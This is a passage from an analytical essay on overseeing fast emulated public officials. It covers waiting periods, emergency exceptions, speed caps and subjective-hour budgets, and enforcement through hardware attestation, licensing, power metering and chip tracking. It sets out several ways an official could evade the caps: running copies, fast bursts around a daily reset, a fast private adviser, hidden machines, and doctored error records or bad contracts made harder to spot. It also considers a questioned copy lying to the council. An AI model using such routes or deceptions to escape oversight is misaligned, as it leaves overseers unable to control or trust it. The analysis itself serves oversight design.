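The first part grows by *c* with each extra day. The second part shrinks by *p* × *L* × *h* × *e*^(−*hd*) a day, quickly at first and then more slowly. The cost is lowest when the two rates are equal, which gives:

*d* = (1/*h*) × ln(*pLh*/*c*)

Suppose the official approves a building contract. A day's delay costs $100 (*c* = 0.1, in thousands of dollars), one contract in a hundred is bad (*p* = 0.01), and a bad one loses the city $1 million (*L* = 1,000). Overseers have an 18% chance of finding a bad contract in the first day and a 63% chance of finding it within five days (*h* = 0.2). Then *pLh*/*c* is 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and dividing that by *h* gives a best wait of about 15 days.

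| Wait | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from bad contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 7 days | $700 | $2,470 | $3,170 |
| 15 days | $1,500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 30 days | $3,000 | $25 | $3,025 |
| 60 days | $6,000 | Under $1 | $6,000 |

The inputs are invented, but small errors in the wait don't change the cost much. Ten days would cost about $2,350 and twenty about $2,180. The best wait grows slowly with the stakes because the formula takes a logarithm. A contract that could lose the city $10 million would need about 26 days. If *pLh* is smaller than *c*, the best wait is zero, which with these figures applies to any decision that could lose the city less than $50,000.

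The model assumes that overseers can stop a decision as soon as they find a problem. If a council needs five days to meet and its lawyers need one more, the city should lengthen the waiting period by those six days, from 15 to 21. A single auditor with the power to extend the wait could make most of the added days unnecessary.

### How speed changes the calculation

The speed factor *s* does not appear in the formula. Residents wait and overseers read in calendar time, so the best wait is fifteen days for both slow and fast officials, all else being equal. But a fast official will probably have more decisions pending at once, so each gets less of the overseers' attention, which lowers *h*.

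| Detection rate (*h*) | Best wait | Bad contracts still unnoticed at the end | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 days | 5% | $2,000 |
| 0.1 | 23 days | 10% | $3,300 |
| 0.05 | 32 days | 20% | $5,200 |
| 0.02 | 35 days | 50% | $8,500 |
| 0.01 | None | 100% | $10,000 |

As detection gets worse, the best wait lengthens to about 37 days, then drops to zero because overseers find too little to justify the delay. If the official worked so fast that twenty times as many decisions were pending, and overseers divided their attention equally among them, *h* would fall from 0.2 to 0.01 and the waiting period would be useless.

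A longer waiting period does not give an overseer more time for each decision. Suppose an auditor works eight hours a day and must check 400 planning decisions a day. She has 72 seconds for each, whether the decisions wait ten days or thirty, because a longer wait also leaves more decisions pending at once. Extra days help with things that take time but little of the auditor's attention. A neighbour might return from holiday and see the notice, or a losing bidder might ask an engineer about the winner's price. Waiting periods therefore suit decisions that the people affected will read. For decisions that nobody outside the office notices, the city would do better to limit how many can be pending.

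Speed could also shorten the wait. If an official at *s* = 100 used its extra time to check its work and made only one bad contract in a thousand, the best wait would fall to three and a half days. Overseers would need good records of past mistakes to know that the error rate was this low, and the official would have a reason to make those records look good. It could also use its extra time to make a bad contract harder to recognise, which would lower *h* again.

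### Whether the official should think during the wait

An official that keeps thinking during the wait can correct itself. At *s* = 100, a fifteen-day wait gives it four subjective years to reread the contract, answer bidders' questions and withdraw the decision if it finds a mistake. It can also work on other cases, so a city would still get most of the benefit of speed on any task that can wait fifteen days.

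An emulated official can also use the waiting period to prepare later decisions that build on the pending one. In the earlier example, a council that took ten days to respond faced 200 decisions, each relying on the one before. With a fifteen-day wait, none of them would have taken effect by then. If the city also made each decision lapse when the one it relied on was cancelled, the council could cancel with little disruption. The council could still face 200 announcements, and residents might act on some of them early, for example by buying a house near a school the official had promised to expand.

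The city could instead pause the official after each decision until the wait ended. A paused official could not prepare arguments against its critics or plan its next move, but it also could not answer questions or do other work. If each decision took five subjective days, an official at *s* = 100 would make about 24 decisions a year, fewer than the 73 a human official would make working straight through.

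A compromise would extend the idea of keeping an election-day copy as a witness. The city could save another copy at each important decision while the original carried on. The council could wake that copy, which would remember its reasons as if it had just signed. By the fourteenth day, the original would have had almost four years of its own time to think of better reasons than its real ones. Comparing the two accounts might reveal something, but a copy might still lie, and it would know that the council was waking it because someone had doubts. The city would also have to decide what to do with the copies after questioning them, which is a hard question if they are conscious.

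### Emergency exceptions

Almost every waiting period has an exception for emergencies. In the United States, agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The final rule then takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days if it is a major rule, meaning one with a large effect on the economy. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", which the law defines as "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*.

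GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined the 1,177 major rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 (11%) without first publishing a proposal. Twelve were direct final rules, which an agency must withdraw if it receives adverse comments. The other 116 were interim final rules, which an agency issues before asking for comments. Agencies claimed the Administrative Procedure Act's good cause exception for 82 of these. For most of the rest, they relied on other exemptions in the act or on separate laws that waived the usual steps.

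Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and between two and ten in each other full year. Use of the exception rose in a real emergency and fell when it ended, which is some evidence that agencies did not make a habit of it. GAO did not assess whether their reasons were good. An earlier GAO study of 568 major rules from 2003 to 2010 found that about 35% had no published proposal. That study counted more kinds of rule, so the difference does not prove that agencies have become more restrained.

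Emergency rules also tend to outlast their emergencies. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 interim rules but never followed 64 of them with a final rule. Some of the 64 may not have needed one, since 30 governed a pandemic loan programme. But GAO could check whether agencies had addressed the comments in a final rule only where they issued one. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum also directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment where the exception allowed it, which extends a power associated with disasters to deregulation. GAO says the long-term effect is not yet known.

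Having to state good cause would hardly restrain an emulated official, so a city would need other limits. It could make emergency orders lapse unless the mayor consents, and also allow only, say, five of them every three months. The cap would give the official a reason to save them for events like floods and fires. Once it had used all five, it would have to call the mayor if another emergency arose.

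### Crises, rivals and secrets

A fixed wait can do more harm than the decision it delays. Sandberg notes, following Nick Bostrom, that waiting in a risky state can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. If a dam is leaking, each day without repairs is another day on which it might burst. The formula allows for this through *c*. With the figures for the building contract, the best wait is zero once a day's delay costs more than $2,000, and delaying repairs to an unsafe dam would cost far more than that. But the official would usually be the one estimating the cost. The council could avoid this by setting a wait for each kind of decision in advance, with none for urgent repairs and a long one for demolitions.

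Waiting also puts a city at a disadvantage against rivals that do not wait. Sandberg describes "fastest takes all" contests, where being first matters more than being good and competitors neglect safety to get ahead. A city that waits fifteen days before signing with a car manufacturer may lose the factory to a city that signs the same afternoon. If both cities shorten their waits, they lose the protection of waiting without gaining an advantage over each other.

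A higher authority can prevent this by setting the same minimum for everyone, as the EU did for public contracts. Where no higher authority exists, a city can complete the wait before the contest starts. In January, the council could publish the most it was willing to offer a manufacturer, let objectors respond, and allow the official to sign any deal within that limit in March. This works for foreseeable bargains. It would not help a government whose opponent in a war had a fast commander and no waiting period, where the harm from delay might outweigh any benefit.

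Some decisions fail if people know about them in advance. A tax inspector who must announce a raid fifteen days ahead will probably find the documents gone, and a city that announces which field it wants to buy will probably pay more for it. The city could show its decision only to a few overseers during the waiting period. US merger law similarly keeps companies' filings confidential while the agencies review them.

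Secrecy removes the neighbours and losing bidders who would have spotted mistakes, so *h* falls. The secret may also get out. Sandberg points out that secrets have something like a half-life because of leaks and espionage. If half of secrets leaked within 30 days, 29% would leak during a fifteen-day wait but only 7% during a three-day wait. A city could therefore keep secret waits short, assign an auditor to read each decision, and publish the decision and the auditor's opinion once the raid or purchase was over.

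## What a cap on emulation speed would measure

An official that has to wait fifteen days at *s* = 100 still has about four subjective years to think. A speed cap, which is a legal or technical limit on an emulation's speed factor, would shorten that time. Under a cap of 1, the official would experience the same fifteen days as the council.

A city could apply the cap all the time, or only while the official deliberates on city business. The narrower rule interferes less with the official's private life, but people don't stop thinking about work when they leave the office. An official that kept to *s* = 1 by day and ran at *s* = 100 for eight hours each night would live 34 days in each calendar day, and could spend most of them on a planning dispute that a human official would have one evening to think about at home.

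Nobody appears to have drafted a detailed law limiting the speed of emulations. Sandberg, writing about computers in general, concludes that governments can "mandate speed limits", and cites the delays on stock markets that discourage high-frequency trading. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively argue that society needs to be able to govern any hardware that can run a digital mind, including by monitoring private computers. Their main concerns are crime and the mistreatment of digital minds, but a government with that power could also limit speed.

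### Brain seconds per calendar second

The cap should limit the speed factor, which is the number of seconds of brain activity the computer simulates per second of real time. The law should count simulated time instead of the program's steps, because an engineer could double the simulated time each step covers and give the official twice as much time with the same number of steps.

Simulated time can also be a misleading measure of speed. An engineer could alter the model so that every process in the brain takes half as much simulated time, from the firing of a neuron to the delay before its signal arrives. The official would then think at twice human speed with a speed factor of 1. A cap therefore needs a reference, such as the speed of the same processes in the person whose brain the engineers scanned.

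Other alterations are harder to express as a number. An emulation that did not need sleep would have 24 waking hours a day at *s* = 1, compared with 16 for a person who sleeps eight. An unaltered official could gain nearly as much if the law let it sleep at *s* = 100, because its night would last less than five minutes. A city that wanted equal thinking time would have to hold sleep to the same speed as work.

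How much these changes matter depends on how many of them engineers can find. Hanson expects them to find only a limited set, because brains are complex and poorly understood. If he is right, simulated seconds would be a fair measure of thought for early emulations. That measure would not work for a smaller network trained to copy an emulation's behaviour, because that network does not simulate a brain.

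### Thought that a cap would miss

A cap on the speed of an official's brain would not slow the software the official uses. At *s* = 1, an official could ask a language model for 400 refusal letters and sign them all the same afternoon, and the auditor would have just as many to read. The cap would only ensure that the official had not spent years thinking about how to defend them. Overseers could use the same software, so this is less worrying than a speed advantage that only one side has. But the more an office relies on software for its thinking, the less the cap achieves.

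An official could also do its thinking before the cap applies. A candidate who thought at *s* = 100 during a one-year campaign would have a subjective century to plan its term, and could then obey a cap of 1 from its first day in office. Hanson points out that training one emulation and then copying it makes training cheaper. A political party could pay for that century once and run copies of the candidate in fifty cities.

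Human candidates sometimes prepare for decades, and voters often count this in their favour, so a ban on preparation would be hard to justify. But a city could require emulated candidates to publish their subjective age and say how they had spent the time since the scan. The advantage from preparation would also fade after the election, since earlier plans would not allow for later events.

Advisers are a harder case. An official at *s* = 1 could keep a private copy of itself running at *s* = 100 and adopt whatever the copy recommended each morning. The cap would then apply only to the official who signed the decisions. The city could extend it to everyone who advises the official, but would have to decide whether that included a consultant whose staff were emulations, or a resident who sent a detailed letter.

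### Peak speed and average speed

A cap could limit the official's speed at every moment or its average speed over some period. An average is more flexible, because the official could save its fast hours for an emergency, but it could also use them while the council slept. Under a daily average of 10, an official could run at *s* = 100 for two hours and eleven minutes at night and at *s* = 1 for the rest of the day, which would give it about nine subjective days alone.

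Longer averaging periods allow longer bursts. With a yearly average of 10, an official could live ten subjective years in under four days at *s* = 1,000, then stay paused until the next year. Even a daily limit has a gap if the count restarts at midnight. At *s* = 1,000, an official could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, and live 20 subjective days in 29 minutes. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period, whenever it starts, would close that gap.

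A limit on peak speed avoids these problems, but it would slow the official even while a dam was failing. The city could set a low limit for ordinary days and a higher one for emergencies that someone other than the official had declared.

### Copies and the subjective-hour budget

Running copies of an official can get around any cap on speed. At *s* = 1, one hundred copies together live 2,400 subjective hours a day, as many as one official at *s* = 100, without any copy exceeding the limit. They could also write as many pages as the faster official, so the audit office would need just as many auditors.

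Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that tests an emulation called Emma for about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. The company regularly erases her memory between tests, so copies could share much of the work. Slightly more than five million copies could complete the same number of subjective years in that time without any of them running faster than a human.

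A subjective-hour budget would prevent this by limiting the total subjective hours an office may use per calendar day, counting all copies. With a budget of 240 hours, a planning office could run one official at *s* = 10 all day, or ten copies at *s* = 1. Adding the copies' hours together fits Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of the same program produce twice the experience of one. They also suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what she did last year.

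A budget alone would still allow one official to think very fast for part of the day. Whether that matters depends on how much of a task can be split among copies of the official. In Sandberg's example, one processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but many processors can add them in pairs, keep adding the totals in pairs, and finish in about 20 rounds. Predicting the paths of three stars that pull on one another doesn't divide up this way, because each position depends on the one before.

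An official's work has the same two features. Let *T* be the total subjective hours of thought a task needs, and *C* the longest chain of thoughts that must come one after another. If a cap limits each copy to a speed factor of *s*, and a budget allows the office *H* subjective hours per calendar hour, then:

calendar hours needed = at least the larger of *C*/*s* and *T*/*H*

The table uses invented tasks, a cap of 1, and a budget of 240 hours a day spread evenly, so *H* = 10. The times shown are the shortest possible.

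| Task | Total thought (*T*) | Longest chain (*C*) | Cap only, unlimited copies | Budget only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking 10,000 old refusals | 1,667 hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 days | 7 days |
| Answering 300 objections to a road | 600 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| Drafting a regulation whose parts depend on one another | 400 hours | 300 hours | 12.5 days | 1.7 days | 12.5 days |
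| Working out a long plan to get round the council | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 83 days | 8 days | 83 days |

The cap barely slows the letters and the rechecking, which residents would welcome, but it slows the plan to get around the council. The budget limits how many decisions reach the auditors. A city worried mostly about being outwitted would choose the cap, and one whose auditors were falling behind would choose the budget.

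The cap is weaker against plotting than the last row suggests, however, because copies can work on different parts of a plan at once, except for steps that depend on earlier ones. If the mayor might raise any of 100 objections to a proposal, 100 copies could prepare all the answers in an afternoon by taking one each.

It may be fair to forbid an emulated mayor to use a hundred copies, even though a human mayor is allowed to hire a hundred clerks. Clerks have motives of their own, and one of them might argue with the mayor or talk to a journalist, while copies start with the same motives as the mayor. Hanson also expects emulations to make "spurs", copies that work for a day and then retire or end, so few copies might remain for an auditor to question.

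### Caps of 1, 10 and 100

The table compares three caps for a single official with no copies. It reuses earlier examples, including a council that takes ten days to respond, decisions that take five subjective days each, and audits that take ten minutes a page.

| | Cap of 1 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in one night | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| Decisions before the council responds | 2 | 20 | 200 |
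| Auditors needed | 0.2 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Time to think in a five-minute emergency | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Speed-up on a task that is 80% thinking | None | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Speed-up on a task that is 99% thinking | None | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| Subjective length of a four-year term | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |

With a cap of 1, a city would not have to work out how much speed is safe. Appeal periods, veto deadlines and terms of office would keep the meaning they had when legislators wrote them. But the city would give up all the benefits of fast deliberation, including extra hours of thought in an emergency, and the emulation might no longer seem worth the expense.

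A cap of 10 times human speed keeps about three quarters of the speed-up on an ordinary planning decision, and the council faces 20 new decisions instead of 200. The cap slows the official most on work that is nearly all thinking, such as drafting, which would go less than a fifth as fast as under a cap of 100. A four-year term would last 40 subjective years, fewer than the hundred or so after which performance drops in the story about Emma, and fewer than Hanson's few centuries.

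A cap of 100 would leave most of the problems with fast officials in place. It would also have no effect for a long time, since calculations based on existing chips suggest a speed of only about 5. Even a cap of 10 would not slow an emulation on that hardware. Legislators might find it easier to agree on a limit that doesn't constrain anyone yet, but they would be choosing the number before anyone had seen a fast official work.

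Any of the three caps could also hurt the public if it applied only to officials. If a construction company's negotiator ran at *s* = 100 and the city's at *s* = 1, the company's negotiator would have the equivalent of more than a month to prepare each night, and taxpayers would probably pay more for the bridge. A city could require the company to use a negotiator under the same cap, but it has less power over a foreign government or a rival city.

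### Whether simulated time is subjective time

Calling the budget's unit a subjective hour assumes that an hour of simulated brain activity is an hour of experience. Bostrom and Shulman take this view and give the duration of an experience as "wall-clock time × speed of computation", so running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience.

Shulman and Bostrom had already applied this to welfare in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that if a digital mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, its gain from a longer life should be measured in subjective years. They cite an earlier principle from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that where the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated this principle without arguing for it.

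In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that a pain is worse in itself because it feels longer. He points out that philosophers disagree about what it means for time to feel longer, and considers two explanations. One is that time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to events. This would explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. The other is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more frames. Mogensen finds both plausible, but thinks neither gives a reason why feeling longer should make a pain worse in itself.

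He also doubts that amounts of conscious thought have a natural unit. People's minds are probably similar enough to compare, but he suggests that asking which of two very different minds has had more conscious thought may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

The best argument against Mogensen's view uses emulation. Suppose that tiny probes record all of a woman's nervous activity throughout her life, and a computer later replays it twice, once in under an hour and once over several decades. The two replayed lives would feel exactly alike, so many people conclude that they are equally good. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary for a general audience, Mogensen replies with the example of two steady pains, one lasting a second and the other two seconds. Each instant of one can be paired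 with an instant of the other that feels the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

A commenter on the summary replied that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pauses between steps and does not slow the processor's signals. A pause might matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the replay that took decades would contain no more pain than the one that took an hour.

A speed cap can work without settling this dispute, as long as the emulation stays unaltered. At *s* = 100, the same program produces 100 times as many thoughts per calendar second as at *s* = 1, and 100 times as many frames if it has frames. Every candidate measure of subjective time rises by the same factor, so a limit on one limits them all. If an engineer gave the official more frames without more thoughts, the measures would no longer rise together. The city could then cap thoughts and ignore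 frames, because it wants to limit how far the official can plan ahead of its overseers.

### What slowing would cost the emulation

The dispute matters much more to the emulation. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind can buy more subjective life by paying for faster hardware, which few humans can do. If subjective time is what counts, an official that would otherwise run at *s* = 100 gives up 396 subjective years by spending a four-year term at *s* = 1.

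The loss could be much smaller on Mogensen's view. He considers the speculative possibility that pain comes in short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, and that faster experience packs the bursts closer together. If a burst lasts *x* and a gap lasts *y*, speed could make a pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as bad, which is twice as bad if the gaps are as long as the bursts. If pleasure works the same way, a cap would in that case take away at most half of the official's enjoyment. But the official would still read fewer books and finish fewer projects of its own.

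Some of the lost years may only be postponed. An emulation that does not age could run at *s* = 100 after leaving office and make up the 396 years in about four calendar years. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to minds it restricts for public safety, and think the case is strongest once the restrictions are no longer needed. A city could compensate the emulation with computing time. Making up the years later assumes that the emulation and the city both survive, and Hanson notes that slow minds face more political upheaval in each year they experience.

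Compensating the official later would not restore everything. If its friends were emulations at *s* = 100, they would live 400 years during its term and might no longer know what to say to it. If the official had a human family, though, a cap of 1 would let it have dinner with them every evening without living through months in between.

Slowing an emulation is gentler than much of what people might do to it for safety. In Bradley and Saad's story, engineers deceive Emma, erase her memories and rewrite her values. A slowed official keeps its memories and character, and would mainly notice that the rest of the world had sped up. But Bradley and Saad also consider it wrong to stunt an emulation's development, and an official that had hoped to spend a century studying law could object to a cap on those grounds.

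The complaint is weaker if the limit comes with the office. Judges give up private practice when they join the bench and can return to it by resigning. An official that accepted a cap for four years would be in a similar position. Bostrom and Shulman think rights such as freedom of thought need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, and compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech.

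The only cap that works well also applies at night and at weekends, so it would intrude on the official's private life more than most conditions of employment do. The official's consent may also be less reassuring than it looks. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a large exploited group. A party that wanted obedient officials could look for an emulation that would agree to anything and nominate it everywhere.

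### Votes weighted by speed

Subjective time could also be a basis for giving emulations voting power. Hanson thinks one vote for each emulation would work badly, and he considers votes in proportion to speed as an alternative. Ten copies at *s* = 10 would then have as many votes as one emulation at *s* = 100, so nobody could win an election by making copies and running them slowly. Like a subjective-hour budget, this system would count subjective time.

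Weighting votes by speed suits a society where most voters are fast. In a town of 1,000 humans, a single emulation at *s* = 1,000 would have half the votes. On a council with eight human members and one emulated member at *s* = 100, the emulation would have 100 of the 108 votes. Even with a cap of 10, it would have ten votes to the humans' eight. A town could instead fix the emulations' combined share and weight votes by speed only among them, but it would need another principle to set that share.

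An official under a speed cap would have a reason to understate its speed, whereas emulations whose votes depended on speed would have a reason to overstate it.

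## How a speed cap could be enforced

An emulated official could slow down for meetings and run faster at other times, so overseers would have to measure its speed at the computer that runs it. An official that did not control this computer would need an operator's help to break the cap, so overseers would have to watch the operators too.

Nobody has built a speed limiter for emulations. The nearest evidence comes from proposals for monitoring AI chips, American attempts to control where those chips go, and earlier limits on computers.

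### A clock and a counter in the hardware

The most direct method is to count simulated time and divide it by calendar time measured by a clock, which gives the speed factor. If each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond, an emulation at human speed completes 10,000 steps a second. Under a cap of 10 times human speed, the hardware would delay the next step whenever the count ran ahead of 100,000 steps a second.

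Protecting the clock from tampering matters more than making it precise. An error of one second a day changes the measured speed by about one part in 86,400, but a clock set to run at twice the true rate would let an emulated official run at twice the cap. Overseers could check the clock against an outside time signal at unannounced times.

The counter is harder to secure. A general-purpose chip keeps no record of which calculations belong to a brain, so the program has to report its own steps. Overseers therefore need proof that the operator is running the program they approved. A secure chip can provide this by calculating a short fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signing it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Overseers would send a new random number with each request and require it in the reply, so that the operator could not reuse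 an old report.

Overseers would have to trust the manufacturer to keep the keys secret and trust engineers to examine the program properly. The reports also cover only the chips that send them, so a second copy of the official running on other computers would not appear in them.

Some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, can already sign statements about their identity and built-in software, but they do not count simulated time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could also produce trustworthy measurements of a program's size or hours of operation. Hours of operation would not show how fast an official was running, because an emulation can run all day at any speed.

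*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's use. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor would check every instruction and data transfer, then prove that the chip had stayed within its limits without revealing what it had calculated. This privacy matters for an emulated official because a processor that can read every calculation can in principle read the official's thoughts. Both papers treat the design as a proposal, and several technical problems remain unsolved.

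### Licences that expire

Another option is a chip that runs only while it holds a licence for a limited amount of use. Under a cap of ten times human speed, the city could issue the official 240 subjective hours each morning. The chip would not need a trusted clock, because the licensing office would keep track of calendar time.

A daily licence, like any daily budget, would still allow a burst of very fast thinking. Hourly licences would limit each burst to ten subjective hours, as long as each new licence cancelled any unused time on the previous one. But if the licensing office lost its internet connection, an official with hourly licences would stop within the hour, even during an emergency such as a flood.

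*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the licence check into thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, so that defeating one would achieve little. The blocks could also keep a tamper-resistant record of the chip's activity. The paper acknowledges that a faulty block could stop legitimate work, that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones. A city that adopted such chips would still have to find out whether anyone was running its emulated official on older chips.

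Another proposal would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others. This would work well for limiting emulations, because one would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips in constant communication, so groups of 1,000 would be too small to run an official quickly. But developers of large AI models also connect many thousands of chips, and a group large enough for them could be large enough for an official.

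### The power check

Electricity use gives overseers a limit on speed that does not depend on the chip's own reports. If simulating one second of brain activity takes *E* joules and the computer draws *P* watts, then:

*s* ≤ *P* / *E*

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 10,000 to 40,000 of them would draw 7 to 28 megawatts before cooling. That is about as much as 6,000 to 23,000 American homes use, and it would be easy to see on a site's electricity meter.

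Suppose a machine of 20,000 chips draws 14 megawatts and each simulated second takes 14 million joules. The official then cannot run faster than *s* = 1. If engineers double the software's efficiency, a simulated second takes 7 million joules and the official can run at *s* = 2, while the meter still shows 14 megawatts. The table gives the limit for other values of *E*.

| Basis for *E* | Joules per simulated second | Highest speed factor at 14 megawatts |
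|---|---|---|
| The chips need full power to reach human speed | 14 million | 1 |
| Software twice as efficient | 7 million | 2 |
| The chips at full power reach five times human speed | 2.8 million | 5 |
| The measured efficiency of Graphcore chips, with simple neurons | 1.3 million | 11 |
| A human brain, which uses about 20 watts | 20 | 700,000 |

A safe limit has to use the lowest *E* that anyone could achieve, which makes it either loose or impractical. An auditor who assumed the Graphcore figure and wanted to enforce a cap of 1 would have to hold the site to 1.3 megawatts, too little to run a 20,000-chip machine. Large gains in efficiency are also plausible. The 2026 estimate behind the chip numbers suggests that updating synapses only when a spike arrives reduces the total calculation by 10 to 50 times. Hanson expects emulations to use hardware that needs far less energy than a human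 brain at the same speed. Counting a chip's arithmetic operations instead of its joules has the same weakness, because better software needs fewer operations.

The check also measures the total thinking done on the machine, so it cannot distinguish one official at *s* = 10 from ten copies at *s* = 1. It therefore suits a subjective-hour budget better than a speed cap. The number of chips helps distinguish the two cases, because each copy needs its own memory. By the 2026 estimate, ten copies would need about 200,000 chips and a single official about 20,000.

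An auditor who doesn't know *E* could still detect changes in speed from changes in power. Suppose the machine draws 2 megawatts when idle and another 2.4 for each multiple of human speed. It would draw 4.4 megawatts at *s* = 1 and 14 at *s* = 5, so an official that sped up every night would roughly triple the site's demand. The pattern would be hidden if the hardware drew the same power whatever it was doing, or if the official shared a 500-megawatt data centre with other customers and used less than 3% of the power.

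### Inspection and hidden machines

Inspectors can begin work without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Tracking could start when owners declare their chips, or at the factory, since only a few companies make them. Inspectors need access to the site, and the paper warns that covert data centres may be hard to detect. AI developers can increasingly spread training over many sites, which makes each one less conspicuous.

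The faster an emulated official runs, the closer together its hardware must be. Signals between the two halves of a brain take roughly 10 milliseconds, and light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. At human speed, an operator could in principle put the two halves of an emulation 2,000 kilometres apart without delaying the signals between them. At 100 times human speed the distance falls to 20 kilometres, and at 1,000 times to two. A hidden official that ran fast would therefore need all its chips in one area, and that area would need megawatts of power.

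This advantage shrinks as hardware improves. If an emulation needed only 200 chips, a hundredth as many, it would draw 140 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Inspectors would then have to rely on tracking the chips or on someone who knew about the machine.

According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Similar rewards might persuade technicians to report machines that run faster than the cap, but they might also encourage false reports.

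### Existing tools

The tools in use in 2026 check where chips are, and none limits the speed of a program. Nvidia introduced one called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is a small program on the customer's server that sends basic information about the chips to a cloud service Nvidia manages. It is not a locator built into the chip. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* reports that Nvidia denied Fleet Intelligence contained a "kill switch", a means of disabling chips remotely.

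On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, would have to use the program. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person but has not announced any penalties. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. Customers may still object to the monitoring.

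Congress has considered making checks like these compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need about ten more employees to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

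Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would add a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden country. The department could accept site audits, declarations from a reliable company or a test that times a chip's reply to a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

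A similar test cannot enforce a speed cap. A quick answer to a hard question would prove that an official was running fast, but a fast official could avoid detection by waiting before replying.

Huizenga's text would not direct the department to require kill switches or changes to hardware for location checks. It also would not cover chips inside the United States, so an American city could not use it to slow an emulated official or even to find the official's chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland also reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible before Nvidia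 began to require its own version.

### How earlier limits fared

In 2021, Nvidia limited the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards that the company wanted gamers to have. Nvidia soon released software that mistakenly removed the limit from one model. By May 2022, about fifteen months after the limiter appeared, miners had software that restored full speed.

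An official's operator might lack some of the miners' advantages. Thousands of miners owned the cards, worked in private and could share whatever anyone discovered, whereas a city's official would run on one known machine that inspectors could visit. But a limiter for emulations would also have to recognise a particular kind of program, as Nvidia's did, and Nvidia's mistake shows that a manufacturer can accidentally disable its own limit.

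Export rules have set numerical limits on hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded certain levels of computing power and data-transfer speed. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, which the rules allowed, and the government rewrote the rules in October 2023. In the 1990s, American officials repeatedly raised the limits on exporting fast computers because ordinary machines were catching up. Officials would have to keep lowering a power limit on emulations, because as efficiency improved, emulations could run faster on the same power.

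Some chips also reached China despite the rules. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) quotes Congressman Gregory Meeks as saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this under oath in December 2026 after previously denying it. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth over $100 million each. These cases do not show what share of the chips got through, so they cannot show how many more China would have obtained without the controls.

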